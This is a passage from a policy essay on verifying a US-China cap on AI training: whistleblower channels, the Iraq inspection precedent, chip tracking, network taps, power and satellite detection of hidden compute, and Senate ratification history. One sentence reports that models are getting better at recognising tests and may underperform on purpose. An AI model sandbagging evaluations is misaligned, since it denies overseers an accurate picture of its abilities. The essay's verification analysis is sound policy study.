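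Making retaliation a violation is useful because retaliation may be easier to detect than a training run. Combined with scheduled visits, this rule could allow an engineer's unexplained disappearance to itself lead to an accusation. But the draft's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would decide whether a violation took place.

Any inspection prompted by a report requires consensus in the same council, so China could veto an inspection of a Chinese site. Another version of the article, *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, requires only a majority, but that would make no difference until the council had more than two members.

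Two clauses in the draft also conflict over confidentiality. One requires the treaty's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. The other requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese engineer's report could therefore reach the Chinese government, and even if the body removed the engineer's name, details in the report might identify them. Negotiators would have to state that the confidentiality clause takes priority and allow the body to withhold identifying details as well as names.

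The draft leaves out financial rewards. Its commentary says they would give insiders another incentive but might be seen as paying citizens to turn against their own countries. Its precedents for asylum are open to the same objection, because they came from programmes to acquire a rival's people and knowledge. A 1949 law let the CIA bring up to 100 defectors a year into the United States with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists. These laws show that Washington can promise refuge without Beijing's consent.

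Scher, who co-wrote the draft, is less hesitant about money in the June 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions, which combines the SEC-style rewards with asylum guarantees for whistleblowers and their families. Both the paper and the draft would let the researcher's home country oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. This would reassure that country's government, but it would also put an official in the room with someone who is supposed to be able to speak against it.

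| Proposal | Where insiders speak | Role of their own government | Reward | Refuge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Building secured by the Verifier | Sends the staff, but cannot see what they read | For confirmed reports | Asylum |
| Harack and colleagues | Neutral facility | Receives the pooled result | None proposed | Third state, with family |
| Draft agreement (2025) | Channels run by the treaty body, linked to domestic ones | Sets up the domestic channel and may oversee interviews | Left out | Asylum with family |
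| Scher | Anonymous channels and interviews | May oversee interviews | SEC-style percentage | Asylum with family |

### Iraq's scientists in 2002 and 2003

The United Nations has already tried to give insiders in a closed state a way to speak. In November 2002, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which ordered Iraq to give weapons inspectors private access to anyone they wanted to interview. The inspectors could hold interviews inside or outside Iraq, exclude Iraqi officials, and help interviewees and their families leave the country. The threat of an American invasion gave Iraq a stronger reason to cooperate than an AI agreement could give China.

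Hans Blix, who led the inspectors looking for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that they had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad. All 11 had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at Iraq's monitoring office. By 7 March the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and 10 had accepted the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix said then that he intended to request interviews abroad soon. The inspectors left on 18 March, just before the invasion, without having interviewed anyone abroad.

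The scientists had reason to be afraid. Colin Powell told the Security Council in February that Saddam Hussein had threatened scientists and their families if they revealed secrets, and had ordered that anyone who agreed to an interview abroad be treated as a spy. Powell said this in the same speech that relied on Curveball, so the claim needs caution, but it fits the scientists' behaviour. Hussein Kamel had also talked and then come home, and he was murdered in 1996. The inspectors were uneasy about taking people abroad, and Blix said in December 2002 that they were "not serving as a defection agency".

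Scheduled visits would have solved one of these problems. Each invitation in Baghdad singled out a scientist, who then had to decide whether to accept. If hundreds of people had been required to attend, none of them would have had to explain why they went.

Privacy was a more awkward problem. Blix suggested that the scientists wanted evidence that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike, which an official in the room or a tape recording would have provided. A secure building would take that evidence away, so innocent employees may fear the privacy meant to protect whistleblowers. The Verifier would also have to search everyone who came in, because the security service could tell visitors to carry hidden recorders.

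Most of the scientists who refused were probably not hiding weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Before the war, American officials had treated the refusals as evidence of concealment. This weakens Portnoy's argument that visible suppression is evidence of a breach, because a government that routinely frightens its scientists will do so whether or not it is cheating.

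Reassurances from insiders in a closed state are also weak evidence. A United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), lists whistleblower protections as a way for employees to credibly confirm what their employers claim about AI development. But an employee's confirmation is credible only if the employee could safely have contradicted the employer. Some Iraqi scientists truthfully told inspectors that Iraq's banned weapons were gone, but their statements did not prevent the 2003 war.

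### Why the channel may look like espionage

Washington would want Chinese engineers to meet inspectors regularly, in private, in a building that Chinese security officers cannot enter. Beijing might reasonably think that an intelligence agency would want the same thing. The Verifier would have a list of China's most important AI staff, and every few months it could judge which of them seemed unhappy or short of money. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used an earlier UN inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam's military. Given that history, Beijing might not believe a promise that the building was only for verification.

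Beijing has accepted some foreign inspection. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fare in China, points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese civil nuclear sites alongside two Chinese agencies, both within Party-led ministries. China also belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which, as Scher notes, gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. But under the convention, the inspected state's representatives are present at those interviews. These precedents suggest that Beijing could accept inspectors, and even interviews, while insisting that its own representatives attend.

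Recent Chinese writing on AI verification seems to favour technical methods. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues for cryptographic proof and third-party tests that others can replicate. The closest thing to a shared position is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (late November 2026), by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers. It divides verification into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Interviews could count as oversight, but the abstract does not mention whistleblowers or give personnel-based methods their own category. It also says that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities.

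The espionage objection is an inference from how Beijing treats foreign contact with its AI staff and from the language of its media. It does not amount to a Chinese rejection of insider channels. In August 2026, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *Some lawmakers shooting US in the foot by recruiting informants, excluding researchers* (2026), accused members of Congress of "recruiting informants." American rewards for reports on Chinese laboratories would probably draw the same accusation.

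The Chinese government already pays informants who report to it. Since 2021 China's market regulator has offered rewards for reports of serious business violations, and a company's own staff can receive more than outsiders. Since 2022 the Ministry of State Security has offered cash for tips about threats to national security, including spying. A domestic channel that rewards people for reporting an AI company that exceeds the cap would therefore fit Chinese practice. But an employee could also collect a state security reward for reporting a colleague who had spoken to foreign inspectors.

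Some compromises would make the channel less threatening to Beijing. Inspectors from neutral countries could run the building, and pooling the answers would leave almost no opportunity to pass on secrets or recruit anyone. The agreement could also limit the visitors to company staff. Beijing would be most likely to accept a channel with all these limits, but that channel would help Washington least in finding a secret state project.

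The political climate makes such a channel harder to set up. Former US diplomat Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that trust is low on both sides and that few details have emerged about the AI safety dialogue they announced in May. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the two governments are also discussing a simpler form of access, with the Trump administration pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. If China agrees, that would be encouraging evidence that it can accept reciprocal access to sensitive places, though private access to its people would be a bigger concession.

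### Whether identical rules give equal exposure

The rules would presumably have to apply to both sides. China would then secure a building near the American AI companies, and the companies' engineers would visit it every three months to talk in private. American counterintelligence officers would have the same worries as their Chinese counterparts. Congress would have to change the laws that make such conversations dangerous for the engineers.

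Each government would probably ask to exempt people who do classified work. If both succeeded, the two states would still have identical rules, but neither channel would reach the facilities where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden run.

Even without exemptions, identical rules would have unequal effects. Asylum is worth a great deal to a Chinese engineer who faces prison and very little to an American who can talk to Congress. A $1 million reward also means less to someone who earns half that every year. These differences should make the channel more useful to insiders in the closed state. But a Chinese insider may have to weigh the risk to relatives at home before each visit to the building, a risk an American has little reason to fear.

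Suppose these differences cancel out, and the channel makes insiders on both sides ten times as likely to report. The starting rates are again 1 per cent a year in the open state and 0.01 per cent in the closed one.

| Insiders on each side | Open state, without channel | Open state, with channel | Closed state, without channel | Closed state, with channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 3% | 26% |
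| 30 | 26% | 96% | 0.3% | 3% |

For a violation with 300 insiders, the channel favours the United States. It raises the chance of a report by 23 percentage points in China but by only 5 in the United States, where a violation of that size would probably become known anyway. The reporting asymmetry between the two countries therefore falls from 92 points to 74.

With 30 insiders, the same channel raises the chance of a report by 70 points in the United States and by less than 3 in China, and the gap between the two countries grows from 26 points to 93. American insiders already have other outlets, so the channel may not increase their reporting rate tenfold. But even if it only doubled that rate, the chance of a report would rise to about 45 per cent, still a much larger increase than China's. As AI systems take over more of the research and projects need fewer people, identical rules would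 therefore become a worse bargain for the United States, unless it wanted help catching its own violators.

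## Deciding what technical verification must cover

If insiders in a closed state stay silent, technical checks must catch the violations that insiders in an open state would report. The chance that two independent methods both miss a violation is the product of their miss rates.

Suppose the Verifier will accept insiders and technical checks together missing 1 per cent of violations. In the earlier example with 300 insiders on each side, insiders miss 5 per cent of violations in the open state and 97 per cent in the closed one. Technical checks could therefore miss up to 20 per cent of violations in the open state (0.01/0.05), but only about 1 per cent in the closed state (0.01/0.97).

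The open state's allowance shrinks quickly when a run is short or few people know about it.

| Case | Insiders miss | Technical checks may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open state, 300 insiders, one year | 5% | 20% |
| Open state, 300 insiders, three-month run | 47% | 2% |
| Open state, 30 insiders, one year | 74% | 1.4% |
| Closed state, 300 insiders, one year | 97% | 1.0% |

To catch small or fast projects, the Verifier therefore needs technical checks in the open state that are nearly as good as those in the closed state. A better reporting channel would not relax the requirement much either. If it made insiders in the closed state ten times as likely to report, the Verifier could accept technical checks that miss 1.4 per cent of violations instead of 1.0.

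### Why the two methods are not independent

Some precautions defeat both insider reporting and technical checks. A guarded military site keeps out inspectors as well as journalists, and staff loyal enough to keep a secret may also be willing to fool a sensor. The combined miss rate therefore depends on how often insiders miss the violations that technical checks have already missed. If technical checks miss 20 per cent of violations, and insiders miss 25 per cent of those rather than 5 per cent, the combined miss rate is 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

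The link can also help the Verifier, because deceiving the technical checks would require engineers, who might talk. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chipmaker would normally learn of a change to an existing design, because the change needs several approvals and the company tests for anomalies.

Suppose the deception involves 100 engineers in addition to the 300 insiders. In the open state, the insiders' miss rate falls from 5 to 1.8 per cent, and the combined rate falls below 0.4 per cent. In the closed state, the insiders' rate falls only from 97 to 96 per cent. The extra witnesses therefore help least in the closed state, where the Verifier most needs them, unless some of them work abroad. If a factory in Taiwan makes the chips, the people who would notice a changed design live in an open society. The Verifier loses that protection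 if China makes the chips itself.

### Checking the work that a state declares

Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's task into four subgoals.

| What the Verifier must establish | Main technical checks | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work is what the Prover says it is | Signed records from chips, network taps, rerunning samples | Designs and small pilots |
| Declared work has the required properties | Comparison with the cap, or tests of the model | Simple for a cap, immature for a model's abilities |
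| Known data centres do no other work | Power sensors, limits on connections between chips, inspectors | Inspectors could start now, sensors need research |
| No compute is hidden | Chip records, satellite images, electricity data | Useful for large sites, weak for small or disguised ones |

A state that wants to cheat will choose the subgoal where it is least likely to be caught. If the Verifier catches 99.9 per cent of false declarations but only half of hidden data centres, its overall miss rate is therefore about half. The 1 per cent target applies to each subgoal separately. Baker and colleagues add that a state could combine small violations under several subgoals, so they suggest stricter thresholds for each subgoal.

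If a company declares the size of a training run, the most direct check would use security features inside the chips, which could sign a record of the code and data behind each result. But the Verifier would have to trust chips that the Prover's own suppliers may have designed. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology, and companies often cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

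In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 such mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. One of them is a tamper-resistant on-chip meter that counts the chip's operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the meter, and that it would take another 4 years to become widespread. If the firms had started when the paper was published in April 2026, the meter would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

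The Verifier could avoid relying on the Prover's chips by rerunning parts of the work elsewhere. The Prover would save snapshots of the model during training. The Verifier would rerun randomly chosen segments of the training on a cluster that both sides had secured, and check whether the results roughly matched. If a share p of the records is false, checking k of them at random finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting a Prover who had falsified one record in a thousand. If one record in ten were false, 44 checks would give a 99 per cent chance of detection.

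This is the same formula as for insiders, but the Verifier can increase k by doing more checks, whereas it has little control over how many insiders there are or how willing they are to talk. For this subgoal, a miss rate of 1 per cent looks achievable in principle, as long as the records are complete and the reruns are reliable.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a network tap to make the records complete. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of everything that passed. The Verifier would receive only the hashes, but could later demand the data behind any of them. The Prover would then send that data to a secure facility for checking, and could not alter it without changing its hash. Passive optical splitters would let the Prover confirm that only hashes reached the Verifier, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

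The tap's designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but so far they have published only a design. The tap would not stop secret work inside the data centre, though it should stop the Prover from sending the results out over the network. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, the institute whose researchers wrote the 2025 draft agreement, points out that the tap would also have to catch nearly all the traffic. It adds that the Verifier has an advantage over defenders in ordinary computer security, who have to stop every attack, because a state that has agreed to monitoring loses if the Verifier catches it once.

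Some working hardware exists. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with rerunning on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. However, Amodo is describing its own product, and a rack is tiny compared with the data centres of 100,000 chips or more that Cankaya and colleagues want their device to handle. People would still have to reveal what a good forgery conceals, such as code or data engineered to pass the rerun.

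The second subgoal is easy under a cap. Once the Verifier has confirmed the size of a run, it only has to compare that number with the limit. A rule about what a model can do is much harder to check, because the Verifier would have to test the model. Scher notes that current tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, and that models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. A researcher who knew that a model had underperformed on purpose could give the Verifier information that no sensor would show.

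### Accounting for every known chip

A company could declare one run honestly and hide another on the same chips. To detect this, the Verifier could use power sensors to estimate how much computing the chips did, then subtract the declared work. Baker and colleagues list three warning signs: the declared work seems to have taken too long, it used too much power, or the detailed readings do not match it.

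A measurement error that is small in one data centre could hide a whole frontier run if a state spread the work across the country. Suppose the sensors can account for a data centre's computing to within 5 per cent. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, the unexplained part could equal the work of 500 chips, too few for a frontier run. Across a country with a million monitored chips, it could equal the work of 50,000. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that about 20,000 H100s could train a model with 10^27 operations in two years.

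Sensors might also recognise training by its pattern of power and network use. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but only in cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. He also found no published study of how often power readings would produce false alarms. Baker and colleagues think these external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate large errors. Reducing those errors might require a device for every chip, or millions in all.

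Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to the rest of the world. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger quantities of data that chips exchange in ordinary training. The approach would require access to the building but not to any code. Ansari warns that the limit may not stay effective, because startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

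The Verifier also has a low-tech fallback. Inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and, if they could not establish what the chips were doing, confirm that the owner had switched them off. Ansari considers physical inspection ready to use now. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), argues that this fallback makes the problem of verifying known chips solvable, because a complete shutdown remains reliable when other checks fail. A shutdown would also stop the data centre's legitimate work, so states would want to use it sparingly. Insiders matter less when inspectors are in the building, though a technician might still notice something a camera had missed.

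### Finding hidden compute

None of these devices helps with a data centre that the Verifier does not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden capacity is the part most likely to fail. The Verifier can try to find a hidden data centre either by tracking chips from the factory or by searching for the building.

Tracking new chips is fairly promising because so few companies make them. TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but identified the facilities housing only 15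 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Parshall estimates that a million H100s could handle fifty runs of 10^27 operations at once. Most of these chips probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has asked about them, and an agreement could require chip makers and owners to disclose their records. But the Chinese government would control access to the records of chips made in China, so checking records would work least well for the chips the US government knows least about.

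Large buildings are easier to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that their cooling equipment is hard to hide from satellites, and that the facilities the hub tracks took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page listed a report on Huawei's Horinger data centre, so outsiders can study at least some large Chinese sites, although a known company facility is much easier to study than a secret one.

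Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. This estimate rests on a single analysis, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They think the Verifier cannot rule out a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s if a state is actively hiding it. The 20,000 chips in Parshall's example fall within that range.

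Parshall suggests looking at electricity instead. His 20,000 chips would draw about 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes. He assumes that a cluster could hide behind another user's meter only if that user's load was at least five times the cluster's. He finds only about fifty industrial sites in the United States that could conceal a cluster of this size, so inspectors could visit all of them.

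Even a cluster of 16 chips uses about as much electricity as 20 households, day and night. The Canadian utility BC Hydro compared readings at about 9,000 points on its grid to find cannabis growers who were each stealing roughly that much power, and it cut annual theft by more than 80 per cent. Searching for AI clusters this small would produce many more suspects. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios there would be about as many inspections as the US workplace safety agency carries out, roughly 30,000 a year.

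Parshall is mainly concerned with well-funded private groups, and he leaves out power that a site generates off the grid. In China, the government controls the electricity companies and could withhold or alter their readings. The method could help the government find a company that had broken the cap without permission, but the United States could rely on it only with its own meters or some other way to confirm the data.

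The Verifier can combine methods to reach 1 per cent, even if no single method does. If chip records, satellite images and electricity data missed 20, 20 and 25 per cent of hidden sites independently, together they would miss 1 per cent. But a protected state site might well have undeclared chips, a disguised building and its own power supply, so all three methods would fail together. Human sources, such as construction workers, suppliers and officials, are therefore most useful for finding hidden compute, but in a closed state they are also the people the government has the most reason to silence.

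### A cap on training and a ban on research

Technical checks can replace insiders much better for some rules, such as a cap of 10^27 operations, than for others, such as a ban on developing better training methods.

To break the cap within two years, a state would need Parshall's 20,000 chips, at least 5,000 square metres for the chips and their cooling, and as much electricity as a small city uses. It would have to keep all of this running until the model was finished, so each method would have many chances to detect the project.

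Research can require very little compute. Many of the innovations Scher discusses needed fewer than eight H100s and about 10^21 operations, a millionth of the cap. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. The draft agreement wouldn't even require owners to register clusters below 16 H100s.

Suppose technical checks miss 1 per cent of violations of the cap but 90 per cent of violations of the research ban, and that 30 people know about the forbidden research. At the illustrative reporting rates, the combined miss rate for the research ban would be about 67 per cent in the open state and 90 per cent in the closed one. Neither government could have much confidence in the research ban, and the United States would have less than China. For the cap, the combined miss rate would be at most 1 per cent in either state, even if no insider reported a violation.

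The contrast is less sharp in practice, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Testing an idea properly therefore takes more chips, which makes the researchers easier to detect. Scher also suggests that inspectors check training on monitored clusters for previously undisclosed methods. A secret laboratory could still make a discovery, but could not easily use it on the largest computers.

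Scher would have AI systems screen the code at companies and laboratories that declare themselves, and have those systems report only possible violations. He would also station full-time auditors there, as the US nuclear regulator has done at American nuclear plants since 1978. For covert projects, however, he concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective methods. A research ban would thus depend most on insiders in covert projects, where insiders in a closed state are least likely to talk.

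The height of a cap also affects how easily violations can be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals whose strictest limits on training range from 10^24 operations, in the draft agreement, to 10^27 in two others. At Parshall's rate, 10^24 operations would take 20 H100s two years, or 480 H100s one month. Both clusters are far smaller than those satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that better algorithms will make dangerous abilities possible with less computing, so an agreement would have to lower its cap over time. As the cap fell, violations would become as hard to detect as forbidden research.

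### What intelligence agencies can add

A state can use satellites, intercept messages, break into computers and run spies without the other side's permission. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I, signed in 1972, to New START explicitly let each side use its own technical means of monitoring and forbade the other to interfere. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

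For an AI agreement, intelligence agencies could look for payments to rent chips, unusual hiring, or the construction of an undeclared data centre. If insiders in the closed state miss 97 per cent of violations and technical checks miss 5 per cent, together they miss about 4.9 per cent. Intelligence that independently missed no more than about 20 per cent of the remaining violations would reduce this to 1 per cent.

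The public record does not show that agencies can do that well. Western agencies underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme tenfold and believed Curveball's story about Iraq. Harack and colleagues think that unilateral methods can show the broad shape of another state's activity, such as its investments in chips and power, but cannot reliably show what its computers are doing. Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes because it leaves few physical traces.

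Intelligence also depends partly on insiders. The screening, surveillance and fear that would keep a whistleblower quiet would also keep a spy inside the project quiet. Satellites and intercepted messages are better substitutes for insider reporting because they do not require anyone to talk.

Intelligence agencies may help most by telling inspectors where to look. If the United States suspected a site in China, it could request an inspection without revealing how it had found out, and the inspectors could then collect evidence that the United States would be able to publish. This would partly solve the disclosure dilemma, but it depends on a right to inspect undeclared sites, which states may hesitate to use. Scher points out that no country has ever used the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory.

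### How better monitoring can mean better spying

Most of the technical checks would require Chinese permission, and China would have good reasons to refuse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use the transparency-security tradeoff to explain why arms control is rare. No agreement is possible if one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow. The problem is worst when states cannot monitor each other from outside and when the same facilities are used for both permitted and forbidden work.

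Missile silos avoid much of this problem because they are large, stationary and distinctive, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. Daley places AI between missile silos and biology. A large cluster is an obvious industrial facility, but it may run commercial products one week and military work the next. A monitor checking that a run stayed under the cap could also learn how quickly a country can bring chips into use, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres work for its military.

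A dispute over access has blocked part of an agreement before. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections. An AI agreement could similarly leave out military data centres, but then the checks would not cover the most worrying projects.

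Daley argues that better technology can make this tradeoff worse. Suppose inspectors get better software for analysing chip records. It finds forbidden runs more reliably, but it can also infer the timing of a laboratory's experiments from data that had seemed harmless. China has to consider what future software might infer from records the United States has stored, so it provides less data. That leaves the United States less certain that China is complying, and American opponents of the agreement can use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which increases China's fear of exposure.

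Daley does not show that this cycle has ever prevented an agreement, and Harack and colleagues describe at least one case of the opposite, crediting new methods of verifying missiles with helping to make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. But inspectors would learn much more from records of chip use than they did from counting missiles, which have only one purpose and revealed little about the rest of the Soviet economy.

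The closed state would also give up more secrecy than the open one, even if both accepted identical inspections. Beijing can already learn a great deal about American AI from public sources, so it would learn relatively little more from inspections in the United States. Washington lacks comparable sources in China, and would need intrusive inspections there because Chinese insiders are so unlikely to report.

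### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

The main reply is that a computer can check a rule without showing anyone the data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a method in which both parties examine a program, and one then runs it on its own private data. The other receives only the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data. Human inspectors remember whatever they see, but both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it will report only whether a run stayed under the cap.

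The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this, in which each side kept some of its data from the other. They used confidential computing, a security feature already available on some AI chips. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough to protect commercial models but not state secrets, because its designers did not expect a country like the United States or China to attack it.

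For a treaty, Harack proposes adding a neutral data centre that both governments would guard. The Prover's hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, which fix what the data was without revealing it. The Prover would later bring the data to the neutral site, where computers would check that it matched the commitments and then run the Verifier's tests. The tests could also stay secret, so the Prover could not train a model just to pass them.

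Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing. Several parts of this approach also remain unproven. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chips, which found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their design avoids that problem for the network tap, but not for the computers that would rerun the work. Daley writes that even a series of yes-or-no answers could leak information over time. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

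These methods also apply only to computers that the Prover has declared. Someone has to look inside a military base to establish that it contains no hidden data centre, and cryptography does little to hide what they see there. Complete chip records would reduce the number of visits, because inspectors would not have to search for chips they had already located. If a million chips remained unaccounted for, Washington would have reason to ask for access to many sensitive sites in China, which Beijing would have reason to refuse.

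## Judging whether the United States would accept the agreement

The earlier calculations assumed that the Verifier would tolerate missing 1 per cent of violations, but no law sets that figure. American presidents and senators have decided how much undetected cheating to risk in each arms control agreement individually, and their past decisions are the best guide to how they would treat a cap on training.

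### Who has to agree

A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. Neither party is close to holding 67 seats, so an AI treaty would need substantial support from both. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent.

The president could use an executive agreement instead of a treaty. In 1972 President Nixon took the SALT I limits on offensive missiles to both houses of Congress, where he needed only simple majorities. A president can also make some agreements alone, but would still need an existing statute to compel AI companies to obey. Under a 1961 law, only a treaty or an act of Congress can commit the United States to limiting its armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could disagree about whether a commercial training run counts as an armament under that law.

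An agreement made by the president alone is also easy to abandon. President Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without a Senate vote, and President Trump left it in 2018. Beijing would remember that and might want a treaty because it requires a Senate vote, which is also why the White House would prefer to avoid one.

Intelligence agencies have no vote, but they tell the Senate how well they could monitor the other side. Companies matter because they hold the technical knowledge and would have to admit the inspectors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown on safety grounds. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in the same essay he called a Chinese lead in AI a serious threat, and not only to Americans. Someone who holds both views could support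 a well-verified cap but lobby hard against a badly verified one.

### Nitze's standard for effective verification

In 1988, Paul Nitze, a veteran arms control negotiator, gave the Senate the usual American definition of effective verification. If the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect the violation in time to respond effectively and deny the other side its benefit. This definition allows some cheating to go undetected if it is too small to matter or if there is still time to deal with it.

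The United States usually had years to detect cheating on missile agreements, because a few hidden missiles would not have changed the military balance and a force large enough to do so would have taken a long time to build and test. But a forbidden training run might take months.

If the violator can use the model B months after starting the run, and the other state needs R months to respond, the other state must detect the run within B − R months. Suppose training takes six months, preparing the model for use takes two more, and the United States needs three months to organise a response, such as sanctions that cut off chips. The United States then has five months to detect the run. At the illustrative reporting rates, the chance that at least one of 300 insiders reports the run in that time would be 72 per cent in the open state and about 1 per cent in the closed one.

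The timing is worse if the United States responds by training an equally powerful model. With similar chips and methods, it would need the same eight months, and would stay behind by however long it had taken to detect the violation. It also could not easily take away what the violator had gained, because a government can hide a copy of a trained model, whereas inspectors can watch a missile being cut up. Daley writes that a system which detects a forbidden run only after this point "provides information, not a warning". He recommends checking during training, with a rapid procedure for challenges and penalties agreed in advance, such as tougher inspections or a loss of market access.

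Nitze's phrase "militarily significant" would also need to be defined for AI. A training run 5 per cent above the cap would probably matter little, while one at ten times the cap could matter a great deal. But the cap limits only the amount of computing, and better training methods can make a run below it more dangerous than an older run above it.

### Missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear tests

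The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors could visit Soviet missile bases and monitor the gates of the Votkinsk factory, which still made a permitted missile that resembled the banned SS-20.

Nobody could prove that the Soviet Union had declared every SS-20. Some American estimates were higher than the Soviet figure, and Senator Jesse Helms argued that Moscow was hiding missiles. Supporters replied that cheating would gain Moscow little, because a secret force would gradually become unreliable without test flights, which the treaty banned, and Moscow could hit the same targets with longer-range missiles it was allowed to keep. It also helped that the treaty eliminated about twice as many Soviet missiles as American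 ones, that NATO allies wanted it, and that a conservative president had negotiated it.

The treaty's later history is less reassuring. Inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. American officials later said that Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile in 2008, but the United States did not publicly accuse Russia of a violation until 2014.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had weaker verification, because ordinary chemical plants can make some of the same substances as weapons plants. In 1994 the director of central intelligence, James Woolsey, told the Senate that he could not promise high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones. The Senate still approved the convention in April 1997, by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One condition barred inspectors from sending chemical samples out of the United States for analysis. Senators removed a proposed condition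 that would have required the president to certify, before ratification, that the convention was effectively verifiable.

Supporters argued that Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons, so the convention asked other countries to do what the United States was doing anyway. American chemical manufacturers backed it, partly because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. President George H. W. Bush had signed it, and Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate the previous year, endorsed it shortly before the vote.

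In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. The treaty provided for 321 monitoring stations, many of which did not yet exist, and for inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agreed. Opponents argued that very small tests, or larger ones muffled underground, could escape detection. They also doubted that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without further testing.

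Perfect monitoring would not have removed that second objection. Politics also hurt the treaty's chances. The Senate had acquitted President Clinton in an impeachment trial that February, Republican leaders gave the treaty's supporters less than two weeks to prepare, and 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote. An AI cap could face a similar mix of objections, because some senators would oppose limiting American AI no matter how well the United States could monitor China.

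### The biological weapons protocol

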